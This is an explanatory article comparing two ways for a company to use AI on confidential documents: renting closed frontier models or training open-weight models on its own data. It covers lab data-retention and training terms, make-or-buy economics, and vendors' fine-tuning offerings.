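# Training open models on company data instead of sending the data to frontier AI labs

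## What a company sends to a frontier lab, and what it can train instead

A company that wants to use AI on confidential material, such as contracts, source code or customer records, has two main options. It can send the material to a model run by a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These labs' best models are closed, which means customers use them through the lab's own service or a cloud provider and never receive a copy. The company can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and train it further on its own data.

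Several well-known companies have recently trained their own models. The research firm Forrester lists Thomson Reuters, whose training data covers law, tax and regulation; the legal software company Harvey; and the insurer Travelers, which built a model to support underwriting. But Forrester calls the pace of such releases across most enterprises "a relative trickle". Most companies that use AI on private documents send them to somebody else's model.

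### One request, from the company to the model and back

Suppose a lawyer at a manufacturer wants to check a supplier's draft contract against her company's standard terms. She types an instruction and attaches the draft. The software around the model, called a harness, adds its own standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use, such as a search of the company's contract archive. It may also find relevant passages, for example from the standard terms and last year's agreement with the same supplier, and paste them into the prompt. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, describes this step as augmenting the prompt with data from a store the customer has connected.

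The whole bundle then travels to the lab over an encrypted connection. Encryption protects it on the way, but the model computes on the text itself, so the machines running the model must hold the contract in readable form while they process it.

If an earlier contract would help, the model can generate a search request instead of an answer. The harness runs the search inside the company and sends the results to the lab in another message. A long review can repeat this many times, so the lab may receive documents that the software chose, in addition to the one the lawyer chose to send.

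By the end, the lab has received her instruction, the draft, the retrieved passages and every tool result. It also has the output, because its machines generate it. The output can be more sensitive than the contract, since it may describe where the company's negotiating position is weak. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the outputs, and both inputs and outputs count as the customer's confidential information, but the customer may not use the service to train a competing AI model.

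Some metadata goes along with the content. OpenAI's data guide for developers mentions labels that automatic classifiers attach to prompts when screening for misuse and, separately, account details, usage statistics and billing information. If one of the tools belongs to an outside firm, that firm also receives data, and its own retention policy applies. A company may therefore need to read more than the lab's terms.

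### Processing, retaining, reading and training

A lab can do four things with this material, and people who argue about AI and confidentiality often run them together.

Any customer of a closed model must let the lab process its prompts, which means computing the answers, but processing need not leave a lasting record. Labs offer some customers zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement not to store prompts or outputs after processing, with stated exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that, under ZDR, the company does not store prompts or responses after it returns the response. However, OpenAI may keep a model's intermediate calculations, encrypted, on the machine that made them for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts.

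Retaining means storing the text after the request has finished. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse, or longer where the law requires it. Files uploaded to OpenAI's file store stay there until the customer deletes them or they expire. Anthropic customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can still upload files to its file store, but the agreement doesn't cover those files. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, with exceptions for some customers.

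Reading means access by people, and a lab can store a conversation that no employee ever opens. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which covers its most capable models, states that no staff can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example when an automatic system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Under one arrangement, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Software may still screen every prompt, even where no person may read it. Some exceptions apply whatever the business agreement says. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, even for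 customers with ZDR.

Training means using the text to adjust the lab's own models. It is harder to undo than the lab's other uses of the text, because a lab can delete a log after 30 days but has no simple way to remove what a model has learned from one contract.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they do not train on business data unless the customer agrees. OpenAI says this has been its rule for API data since 1 March 2023, and it states the same default for the business versions of ChatGPT on its enterprise privacy page. Under its contract, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content".

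Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can switch on a setting that lets Anthropic train on what it submits. An employee can also agree in a way that is easy to miss, by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside an answer. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that Anthropic then stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. An administrator can turn the buttons off, and a company with confidential work probably should. Beyond these controls, the customer relies on contracts and audits, because it cannot watch what happens on the lab's machines.

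### Weights, and the ways to change them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model without sending any prompts to its developer.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, usually under a licence that sets conditions. Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, is a recent example. Its full weights are available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). To count as open source under the standard definition, a model must also come with information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with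 this information. A company that downloads an open-weight model can change it as its licence allows, but cannot fully know what data it was trained on.

The base model is the model a company starts with. Its developer has already pre-trained it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and has often taught it to follow instructions as well. Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model does particular tasks.

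In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. For contract review, each example might pair a clause with the comment an experienced lawyer wrote on it. The company needs good examples because the model learns the writers' habits along with the content.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score answers, but it doesn't need example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A grader for the manufacturer's contracts might check whether the answer found every clause that departs from the standard terms. Some companies do more general training first. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters starts with a strong open-weight model, continues its pre-training on the company's own data, and then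 puts it through several stages of post-training.

In retrieval, software finds the relevant documents and puts them into the prompt, as the harness did for the lawyer. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and works with both closed and open models. If the standard terms change, someone replaces a document and the next request uses the new version. Lorica sees retrieval and fine-tuning as solving different problems. Roughly, retrieval can show the model last year's agreement, while training can teach it how this company's lawyers mark one up. Forrester advises companies to compare the lifetime cost of a fine-tuned model with that of a retrieval system before they commit to training. That seems right, since many companies that think they need their own model may only need a better search of their own files.

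### Who holds the weights, and who can see the data

Sending everything to a lab and keeping everything in the building are the two ends of a range.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, direct from the lab | The lab | The lab, within its terms |
| Closed model, through a cloud company | The lab, and the cloud company that hosts a copy | The cloud company on some routes, the lab on others |
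| Closed model, customised by its owner or host | The owner or host; only the customer may use the customised version | The owner or host, including the training examples |
| Open model, trained through a managed service | The service during training; the customer too, if it downloads them | The service, and possibly its infrastructure suppliers |
| Open model, trained and run on the company's own machines | The company | The company |

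In the cloud row, who can see the data depends on the model and the service. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers many labs' models through its Bedrock service. It copies each model into accounts that its own staff operate. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the labs have no access to those accounts and so cannot see customers' prompts or outputs. The customer still has to trust AWS, however. AWS's *Data retention* states that for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Product names can also mislead, because Amazon sells Claude both through Bedrock, where Amazon processes the data, and through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic does.

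A company that customises a closed model gets exclusive use of it but no copy of the weights. OpenAI promises that only the customer can use its custom model, and Microsoft promises the same for models fine-tuned in Azure. The provider can still withdraw the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and its remaining active customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model.

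Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a service that applies reinforcement learning to a company's data and workflows inside the company's "compliance boundary", the area of Microsoft's cloud where that company's own controls apply. The service launched in June as a private preview. Only employees who could already see the data may use a model trained on it, which is a sensible precaution because models can repeat parts of their training data.

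With a managed training service, an outside company runs the training computers while the customer supplies data and settings. Thinking Machines Lab sells one called Tinker, which it runs on its own clusters. The customer writes a script that loads its data and picks a supervised or reinforcement-learning objective. Tinker divides the model and the data among the machines, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, customers keep ownership of their datasets and may download their modified weights for certain open models. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to train on customer content, but it may monitor that content by automatic or manual review, and it relies on other firms' infrastructure, including for storage. The manufacturer would therefore still send its contracts to an outside company in bulk, though it would keep the trained model.

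Only the option in the last row removes the need to send documents to anyone. If the company rents the machines from a cloud provider, it relies on an outsider again, but that provider supplies computers and has no need to look at prompts.

### Own, rent or use both

Companies and their advisers draw three different conclusions from this range of choices.

Several executives and investors hold some version of the view that a company should own the model that learns from its work (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). The best known is Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. "You essentially pay for intelligence twice," he wrote in an essay quoted by PPC Land, first with money and then with the proprietary knowledge that makes the model useful. Microsoft has a stake in the matter, and The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* points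 out that the company helped build the trap he describes. His warning also applies more directly to a lab processing a company's data than to a lab training on it. A company reveals its knowledge in every detailed prompt, but a lab that keeps to its terms may not train on that knowledge without permission. By October, Forlini (2026) was reporting in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that companies increasingly wanted guaranteed control of their data, and that more of them were looking to open models to get it.

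Others would keep using the frontier labs' models. They think these models are better, that a contract can protect the data well enough, and that training its own model gives a company costs and duties it may not want. Most businesses act as if they agree. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were "far from the norm" in companies in August, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

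The remaining view is that a company should use both kinds of model and choose between them for each task. Fitz Nowlan, who leads AI and architecture at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp that he was testing where open-weight models make financial sense. If the benefits outweigh the costs, SmartBear can start sending them some of its prompts.

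## The case for training and owning a model

Nadella posted his essay "The Reverse Information Paradox" on X on 12 July 2026. He writes that a general model gives a company useful answers only after somebody has told it how the company works, and that getting better answers means revealing more. He worries less about documents than about what he calls "exhaust", the by-products of using a model. Nolan quotes his list: "the prompts people write, the tools agents use, and especially the corrections people make".

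To see why Nadella stresses corrections, suppose the model reviews the manufacturer's supplier contract and flags a 60-day payment term as a problem. The lawyer tells it to drop the comment, because this supplier always gets 60 days in return for holding spare stock. That arrangement appears in her correction but not in the contract. One correction is worth little, but a few thousand would describe fairly well how she does her job. Nadella thinks companies lose their know-how this way, "trace by trace, correction by correction, eval by eval", as PPC Land reports. A trace is the record of the steps an AI agent took, and an eval, or evaluation, tests how well a model does a task.

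Nadella also objects to the AI labs' terms. Labs train on public data, but they restrict distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and they reserve the right to learn from how customers use their products. He wants each company to keep its data, traces, evals and adapted weights inside a boundary that nothing crosses without the company's consent, and to train or tune models there.

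Alex Karp had made a blunter version of the argument on CNBC eleven days earlier. Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* reports him as saying that American businesses are "livid". He said they pay for tokens, the units of text that labs charge for, and get no value from them, while the labs steal their "weights and alpha". Alpha is investors' slang for whatever gives a business its edge. SiliconANGLE's *When the sovereign AI diagnosis goes prime time* (2026) quotes him as saying that customers want "control over their compute, their models, their data stack and their alpha". Nadella approvingly repeated that line in his essay. Palantir followed the interview with a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty". The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto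 is a war on how AI makes money* highlights one of its points: "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate."

Karp's charge of theft goes much further than Nadella's argument and has little support. Kahn (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI*, found no evidence that it is literally true. Nadella's argument requires only that a lab learns something valuable from its customers, which it could do without breaking its contracts.

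### How know-how can reach a lab that does not train on customer data

OpenAI and Anthropic both deny training on enterprise data, and their default terms support the denials. But data-security experts told Forlini that the labs may have subtler ways of learning how their customers operate.

AI labs can learn how a company works by sending engineers into it. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places "forward deployed engineers" inside client organisations. They work with managers and front-line staff to learn how a process runs, and connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and tools. OpenAI (2026) announced more than $4 billion of initial investment and an agreement to buy the consultancy Tomoro, which would add about 150 of these specialists. OpenAI expects the venture to help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns, and bring those lessons to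 more organizations".

OpenAI is just as open about this in its job advertisements. *Forward Deployed Engineer*, its advertisement for a London post, lists "eval-driven feedback that changes product and model roadmaps" among the measures of success, and asks recruits to turn working patterns into tools and playbooks that others can use. OpenAI's *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes the group's work as "turning raw customer signal into shipped software, repeatable patterns, and durable products". The team grew from two engineers to 52 during 2025, according to a summary by the software company ZenML of an interview with the team's leader, Colin Jarvis.

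OpenAI deliberately learns from its clients, though these documents don't show that any client's confidential method has reached a competitor. Consultants have always carried lessons from one client to the next, but a lab can build those lessons into a product and sell it to the whole industry at once.

The evals that a lab's engineers write for a client could also help the lab train its models. To build a good contract reviewer, an engineer has to find out what a good review looks like, so the engineer writes evals with the client's lawyers. An eval might contain a draft contract, the five clauses a competent reviewer would flag, and a note of how serious each one is. That is very close to the task and grader that reinforcement learning needs. The engineer could later write a similar eval around an invented contract, without copying a word of the client's, and the lab could train on that.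 OpenAI's advertisement shows that feedback from evals reaches the people who plan its models, but it is only a suspicion that the design of clients' tasks ends up in training. A client that hires such engineers should settle in its agreement with the lab who owns the evals and who may reuse them.

Labs also study how businesses use their products and publish some of the results. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, cites an OpenAI study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI sorted the messages by task and job title and matched them against the organisations' financial results. For each of its Economic Index reports, Anthropic analyses a million transcripts from its API, which customers' software uses to call its models. Chavez adds that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its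 services and add features. Kahn had written in July that such research covered consumer services and direct API traffic, but not customers who reach the models through clouds such as Azure or Bedrock. ChatGPT Enterprise is a business product, so the research covers more than he suggested, though his point about the clouds may still hold.

A lab can learn from aggregates like these which tasks an industry will pay for, but not why one manufacturer gives one supplier 60 days. Chavez thinks the broad picture is valuable enough, and he offers an example from mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent most of a year on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, using OpenAI's Codex among other tools. OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough and set roughly 10,000 AI agents on the same problem. It announced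 a solution on 8 September, the day after Buckmaster posted his results. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. Two days later, after an internal review, it ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. The episode is weak evidence of leakage through a product, because a rumour is enough to explain it, but it does show how much a lab with thousands of agents can do with a hint about where to look.

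The last worry is that the lab becomes a competitor. The best-supported case is that of Figma, a design-software company that had been working with Anthropic on a design tool for Claude. Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, sat on Figma's board. According to reporting by The Information that Kahn summarises, Figma withdrew after finding that the tool competed with its own product much more directly than it had understood, and Krieger left the board. Kahn says only that Anthropic may have used its access to build the rival product.

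Other accusations have weaker evidence. The investor Jason Calacanis alleges that Anthropic used data from Cursor, a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude, to develop its own Claude Code. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, points out that Anthropic worked with Eli Lilly and other drug companies before announcing its own drug-development programme. Anthropic presents that programme as a way to improve its scientific tools. A lab can see that coding assistants are popular without reading customers' data, so a competing product does not prove misuse.

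Kahn concludes that most large companies have little to fear, since Anthropic is not going to start building jumbo jets. That seems right for Boeing, but it is less reassuring for a company that sells software or professional advice. Owning a model, however, would prevent only some of the ways a lab can learn a company's business. If a company trains its own model but invites a lab's engineers to redesign its workflows, the engineers still learn how the company works.

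### Arrow's paradox and the decision to make or buy

Nadella took his title from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, in a paper on why free markets invest too little in research. Arrow wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". An inventor who offers a factory a cheaper way to harden steel, for example, has to explain the method before the factory can judge what it is worth, and by then the factory has no reason to pay. Patents partly solve this problem by letting the inventor disclose an idea without giving away the right to use it.

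In Arrow's version, the seller takes the risk of disclosure. Nadella argues that AI moves the risk to the buyer, who must tell the seller how its business works to get any use out of the purchase. The problem grows with time because the seller keeps learning about the customer, while the customer learns very little about what the seller has learned. He thinks companies need some equivalent of the patent.

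The analogy is good but not exact. Arrow's factory has the method once it hears it, but a lab that computes an answer and deletes the prompt has acquired nothing. The reversed paradox therefore holds only to the extent that the lab stores, studies or remembers what it receives. A confidentiality clause can prohibit much of that on paper, though the customer can hardly ever check whether the lab complies. Nobody knows how much value leaks, and PPC Land points out that Nadella cites no empirical research and proposes no way to measure the transfer.

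Older theory bears more directly on whether to own a model. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets organise production so well. He answered that using a market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and writing a contract. A company does a job itself when that costs less than arranging for someone else to do it.

Oliver Williamson later worked out when the costs of contracting are high. He put most weight on asset specificity, meaning how much value an asset loses outside one relationship. A standard example is a die that stamps the door panels of one car model. Before the die is made, the car maker can choose among suppliers. Afterwards, the car maker and the supplier depend on each other, and because no contract covers every contingency, either can exploit that dependence to demand better terms, which economists call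 hold-up. The more specific the asset, and the more often the parties must deal with each other, the stronger the case for bringing it inside the company.

Like the die, a model tuned on one manufacturer's contract decisions may be very useful to that manufacturer and nearly worthless to a hospital. If a lab holds the tuned weights, it can raise the price or retire the underlying model, and the manufacturer cannot take the weights elsewhere. OpenAI's customers are facing this problem as the company winds down fine-tuning.

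By the same theory, a company should get a model's general abilities from somebody else and own the part that holds its own knowledge. Thousands of companies want a model that can read English and write code, so those abilities are not specific to any of them, and each would waste money building them alone. Open weights make the split practical, because the company can download the general model and keep whatever it adds.

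But a library of past decisions, a file of corrections and a good set of tests can be worth owning instead of model weights. They are just as specific to the company, and they remain useful when a better base model comes out. Nadella himself advises companies to create private evals and to keep ownership of their traces and feedback. A company can do both while renting a closed model, provided that it also controls what the lab keeps.

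### Judgement that nobody has written down

The positive reason to train a model is that some of what experts know can't be written into a prompt. The fear of data leaks is mainly a reason to be careful with labs.

In a June essay, Nadella argued that every company will have to build AI capability that it owns, which he calls "token capital", alongside the knowledge and relationships of its staff. In a passage quoted by the blog e-Literate, he wrote that each improved workflow produces better training material, which speeds up "the accumulation of tacit knowledge unique to the firm". Tacit knowledge is what people can use but cannot fully explain. His July essay borrows a related idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place and that nobody at the centre can hold it.

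A manufacturer's lawyer may accept a low cap on liability from one supplier and refuse the same cap from another. She can state a rule if asked, but she'll also make exceptions to it for good reasons she has never put into words. Adding her rule to the prompt helps, but it leaves out those exceptions, which her past decisions include.

Suppose the company collects 2,000 clauses with her decision on each. It can train a model on 1,800 of them to predict her decision from the clause and the facts of the deal, then test whether its predictions match her decisions on the other 200. If they do, the model has learned some of the pattern in her decisions without anyone having to write it down. The hedge fund Bridgewater similarly trained an open-weight model on its own experts' labels.

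A label gives the right answer, while a trace, the record of an agent's work, also includes the searches the agent ran, the documents it opened and the point at which a person stepped in. When a person corrects the agent's answer, the company has both a worse answer and a better one. If the company later learns how a deal turned out, it can use the outcome to score the whole attempt. Employees produce much of this material during ordinary work, which is why Nadella expects the advantage to compound.

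A rival can rent the same frontier model, but it cannot buy those records. If it hired the lawyer, it would get her future judgement but not the file of past cases. This is the strongest part of the argument for training, although it assumes that the company's judgement is better than its rivals', or at least usefully different. Many companies review supplier contracts in much the same way, so a model trained on one company's reviews would give it little advantage. The records are also poor training data if the experts who produced them contradict one another.

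If the agents run on a closed model, their traces contain that model's outputs, and the lab's terms may limit which models a customer can train on them. Nadella expects companies to demand the right to use such outputs in their own training.

An owned model also doesn't have to match frontier models at everything. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December Nadella already considered AI capable enough for much office work. He advised companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing a model. For a narrow, repetitive task, a smaller model trained on how the company works could be the better choice.

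### Who gains if companies believe it

Nearly everyone who makes this case in public has something to sell. Microsoft sells Azure, the cloud in which a company would build its private training environment, and it announced a service for tuning models on company data the month before Nadella's July essay. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, agrees with Nadella that companies should be able to switch models, but wants them to be able to switch clouds just as easily. He points out that Nadella's advice would steer investment to Azure, which profits whichever model wins. Nolan notes that Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, so its interests are mixed.

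Palantir's interest is more direct. Karp was on CNBC to promote a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia that lets customers run Nvidia's open-weight models on their own infrastructure, and Palantir's shares rose about 9% that day. His complaint that labs charge by the token also suits Palantir, which, according to Kahn, charges a share of the value it creates. Some governments have applied the sovereignty argument to the company. The Next Web reports that France's foreign intelligence service replaced Palantir with a French supplier.

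The investors are not neutral either. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called Karp "exactly right" on the podcast he co-hosts with Palihapitiya. The technology site BetaKit notes that Karp, Sacks and Palihapitiya have interests in Anthropic's competitors. Calacanis and Palihapitiya were early backers of Palantir.

Vendors also wrote several of the articles that spread the argument. Chavez runs a privacy-software company. Fortune (2026) published a defence of Karp by an author whose company sells software that works without the cloud. In *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* (2026), Jeffrey Morgan advises businesses to make zero retention their default. He heads Ollama, which makes software for running open models.

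None of this makes them wrong, and OpenAI's own recruitment pages support part of what they say. But it is a good reason to discount the word "stealing", and to ask any vendor who uses it what its own contract lets it learn from customers. The labs' reassurances need the same caution. Anthropic, for example, has 41% of the enterprise market, according to BetaKit, and would lose business if its customers trained their own models.

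## The case for renting frontier models, or using both

A company can suspect that the labs learn something from their customers and still decide that the best available model is worth it. Besides reviewing supplier contracts, the manufacturer's lawyer might spend a week comparing two countries' export rules, summarising a witness statement and repairing a broken spreadsheet. A frontier model can help with all of this on the day the company signs up, whereas a model trained on supplier contracts would mainly help with those contracts. Herrera (2026) writes in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* that closed models generally cost more and allow less customisation, but are ready out of the box.

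A company that rents also doesn't need a training team. Running an open model takes more technical expertise, as Forlini points out, and may mean giving up the best performance in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Training one takes even more people. Thomson Reuters had roughly 30 scientists and engineers on its core effort, and most manufacturers employ nobody who has done this work.

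A company that rents its models also gets better ones without retraining anything, and better models come out often. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from different developers. According to Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs*, 81% of the tokens the gateway handled in July 2026 went to models that had not been on it six months earlier. A company with its own model has to decide, whenever a better base model comes out, whether to start again from that one. The business-software company C3 AI has done so across five generations of its model.

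Upgrading a rented model still takes some work. Vercel warns that a prompt written for one model can do worse on another, even if the new model scores higher on benchmarks, and that model families format their requests to tools differently. The renter also can't put off the upgrade forever. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview version.

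Renting also helps with security, because the lab secures the machines that run its model and watches for misuse. Closed providers build content filters into their services, and Vercel points out that a customer who switches to an open model loses them. The customer then has to run a separate filter, such as Llama Guard. Filtering matters a great deal for a public chatbot, but hardly at all for a contract checker that six lawyers use.

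Rob Gregory, the chief information security officer at the cybersecurity adviser Optiv, told Forlini that "You're trading control for responsibility", meaning that companies that bring models in-house gain the control and take on the responsibility. If the manufacturer's own server leaks its contracts, for example, the manufacturer has to find and fix the fault. Still, Gregory also calls the risk of a company's data ending up in a model's training "unacceptable".

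The privacy case for renting became stronger on 2 December 2026, when Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers can now run Claude inside their own data centres. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Prompts and answers stay on those machines, Anthropic has no access to them, and neither AWS nor Anthropic trains on them. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among the organisations looking into this option. Few companies have a suitable data centre, but those that do no longer need an open model just to keep documents on their own premises. They would still depend on Anthropic and AWS for the model.

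### Steps short of training an open model

If a frontier model does a job badly, the company can start by improving the prompt. The lawyer could add the standard terms, her rule on payment periods and three reviews she considers good. If that is too much to include every time, the company can use retrieval, or an agent that runs its own searches and checks its draft before it answers.

C3 AI's experience gives some idea of how far these steps can go. Its programmers use a proprietary "Type System" that does not appear in public training data. Lorica reports that retrieval alone produced an 11% pass rate on C3's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised frontier models to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes, which would be fine for an overnight contract review but too slow for a programmer waiting to continue. C3 published these figures to explain why it trains its own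 models, so it had a reason to stress the shortcomings of these methods. Even so, most of the improvement it reports at this stage came without training.

The company can also ask a closed model's owner to customise it by training on examples the company uploads. In one common method, the owner leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. An older white paper from Google Cloud describes how many customers can share one copy of a model, with each customer's adapter added when that customer's requests arrive.

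This can be very cheap for a narrow task. AWS News (2026) summarises an example in which Amazon tuned Nova Micro, one of its closed models, to classify airline customers' requests by intent. The training took an hour and a half, cost $2.18 and raised accuracy from 41.4% to 97%. Some of that gain may have come from the model learning which labels to use, which a longer prompt might also have taught it.

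### What OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer in late 2026

In the GPT-4 era, OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organisations would develop a customised model, and reported that attorneys preferred one such model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. In 2025 it still compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and fine-tuning to "the tailored option", in a report quoted by Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding.

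OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since 2 July, it has refused new training jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It also set a 23 October shutdown date for tuned versions of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini, and recommended newer models as replacements. Customers can keep their training examples but lose the models trained on them.

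OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already fallen behind its best models. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer complained that supervised fine-tuning worked only on versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. By then OpenAI had reached GPT-5.5. Customers therefore had to choose between an old model tuned on their data and a much newer one without tuning. Tessl suggests that stronger models have reduced the need for tuning, which, if true, is a good argument for renting.

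Google still lets customers tune some of its Gemini models, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains. Google Cloud recommends this for tasks whose output is fairly simple and easy to define, such as classifying documents or extracting names from them. Each tuned model combines newly learned weights with the original Gemini model. Google does not release Gemini's weights, so the new weights would be useless elsewhere.

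Google's customers also risk having the models they tuned retired. In spring 2026 one customer was running a live service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down in June. Google did not yet allow tuning on any Gemini 3 model, so the customer asked on Google's forum where to move, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. A later post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, gives the shutdown date as 17 October. By mid-June Google had opened tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). Such customers could then move to a newer model, but they would have to repeat the tuning.

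Amazon offers the deepest customisation of the three. It launched Nova Forge in December 2025, after customers kept asking for a frontier model "that actually just understands my data", as AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, put it in Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025). Most tuning starts from a finished model, but Nova Forge also gives customers checkpoints, which are copies of Amazon's Nova models saved earlier in training. The customer mixes its own data with data Amazon has selected, so that the model learns the company's field without forgetting general skills.

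Amazon argues that companies training open-weight models run a greater risk of such forgetting because they do not have the original training data. Companies can reduce this risk by mixing general data of their own into the training, and Lorica found that they usually do.

Reddit used Amazon's Nova Forge to build a model that moderates content. Reddit's technology chief, Chris Slowe, writes in a testimonial on AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* that the company is replacing several models with a single, more accurate one. Amazon's head scientist, Rohit Prasad, told CNBC that the Reddit model did better than commercially available large models, according to a repost by Newsio. Neither man gave figures, and Amazon has an interest in the result. Still, Reddit's case makes it plausible that a company can get a useful specialist model without using open weights.

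AWS promises customers that "Every model you build stays yours", but they cannot take the Nova weights with them. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* refers to an "Amazon-owned" storage area for the output of training. Bellamkonda's *Amazon Nova Forge Turns Your AWS Spend Into a Proprietary AI Asset* notes that AWS's documentation describes no way to export the weights, and eWeek's *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* says customers cannot take their models off Amazon. Amazon can also suspend a customer's access if its automatic misuse checks find a problem and the customer does not resolve it. Reddit therefore has exclusive use of its model as long as it remains a customer in good standing.

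Customers can now avoid this restriction by using the same Amazon tools to tune open-weight models, including Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026. Herrera reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, invited companies to "fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products". Because Amazon has published Ergo's weights, customers should be able to run their tuned versions elsewhere.

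### Dividing the work between models

Suppose the manufacturer signs 20,000 supplier contracts a year, and nearly all of them follow a few patterns. It could train an open model to compare each contract with the standard terms, and send the few unusual ones to a frontier model. The company can spread the cost of training over many contracts and use the similar ones as training examples. It can do neither for a joint venture that it negotiates once in ten years, so it makes sense to rent the best general model for that.

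Thomson Reuters divides its work in much this way. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, told Lorica that the company's own model, Thomson, handles about 5 to 10% of the inference (running models to produce answers) in its professional assistant, CoCounsel. Thomson mainly analyses documents in bulk, such as the contracts that lawyers must check before a merger. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do much of the rest, along with some smaller models. Thomson Reuters still rents models for most of its work, even though it has invested heavily in its own and has several trillion tokens of professional content to draw on. Similarly, the coding company Cursor offers its own model, Composer, alongside models from other developers.

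Agents strengthen the case for dividing work between models. An agent might call a model 20 or 50 times to finish one business process, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), and many of those calls are routine. A company can use a cheap model for the repetitive steps and pay for a frontier model only where the reasoning is hard.

But dividing work by difficulty can conflict with keeping it confidential. The manufacturer's unusual contracts are likely to include its most sensitive ones, such as an acquisition or the settlement of a dispute, and this arrangement sends those to the lab. A company that cares mainly about secrecy would have to sort its documents by sensitivity as well, and accept a weaker model for some of its hardest work. Any company that divides work this way also has to recognize when a task is too hard for the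 cheap model, which is difficult if the model's wrong answers sound confident.

### What one gateway's traffic can show

Vercel's customers seem to divide their work too. In July 2026, open-weight models handled 36% of the tokens on its gateway, up from 11% in April, but accounted for only 8.6% of spending. Anthropic's models handled 29.8% of the tokens and accounted for 65.1% of spending, so customers paid about nine times as much per token for them as for open-weight models. Even within coding, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

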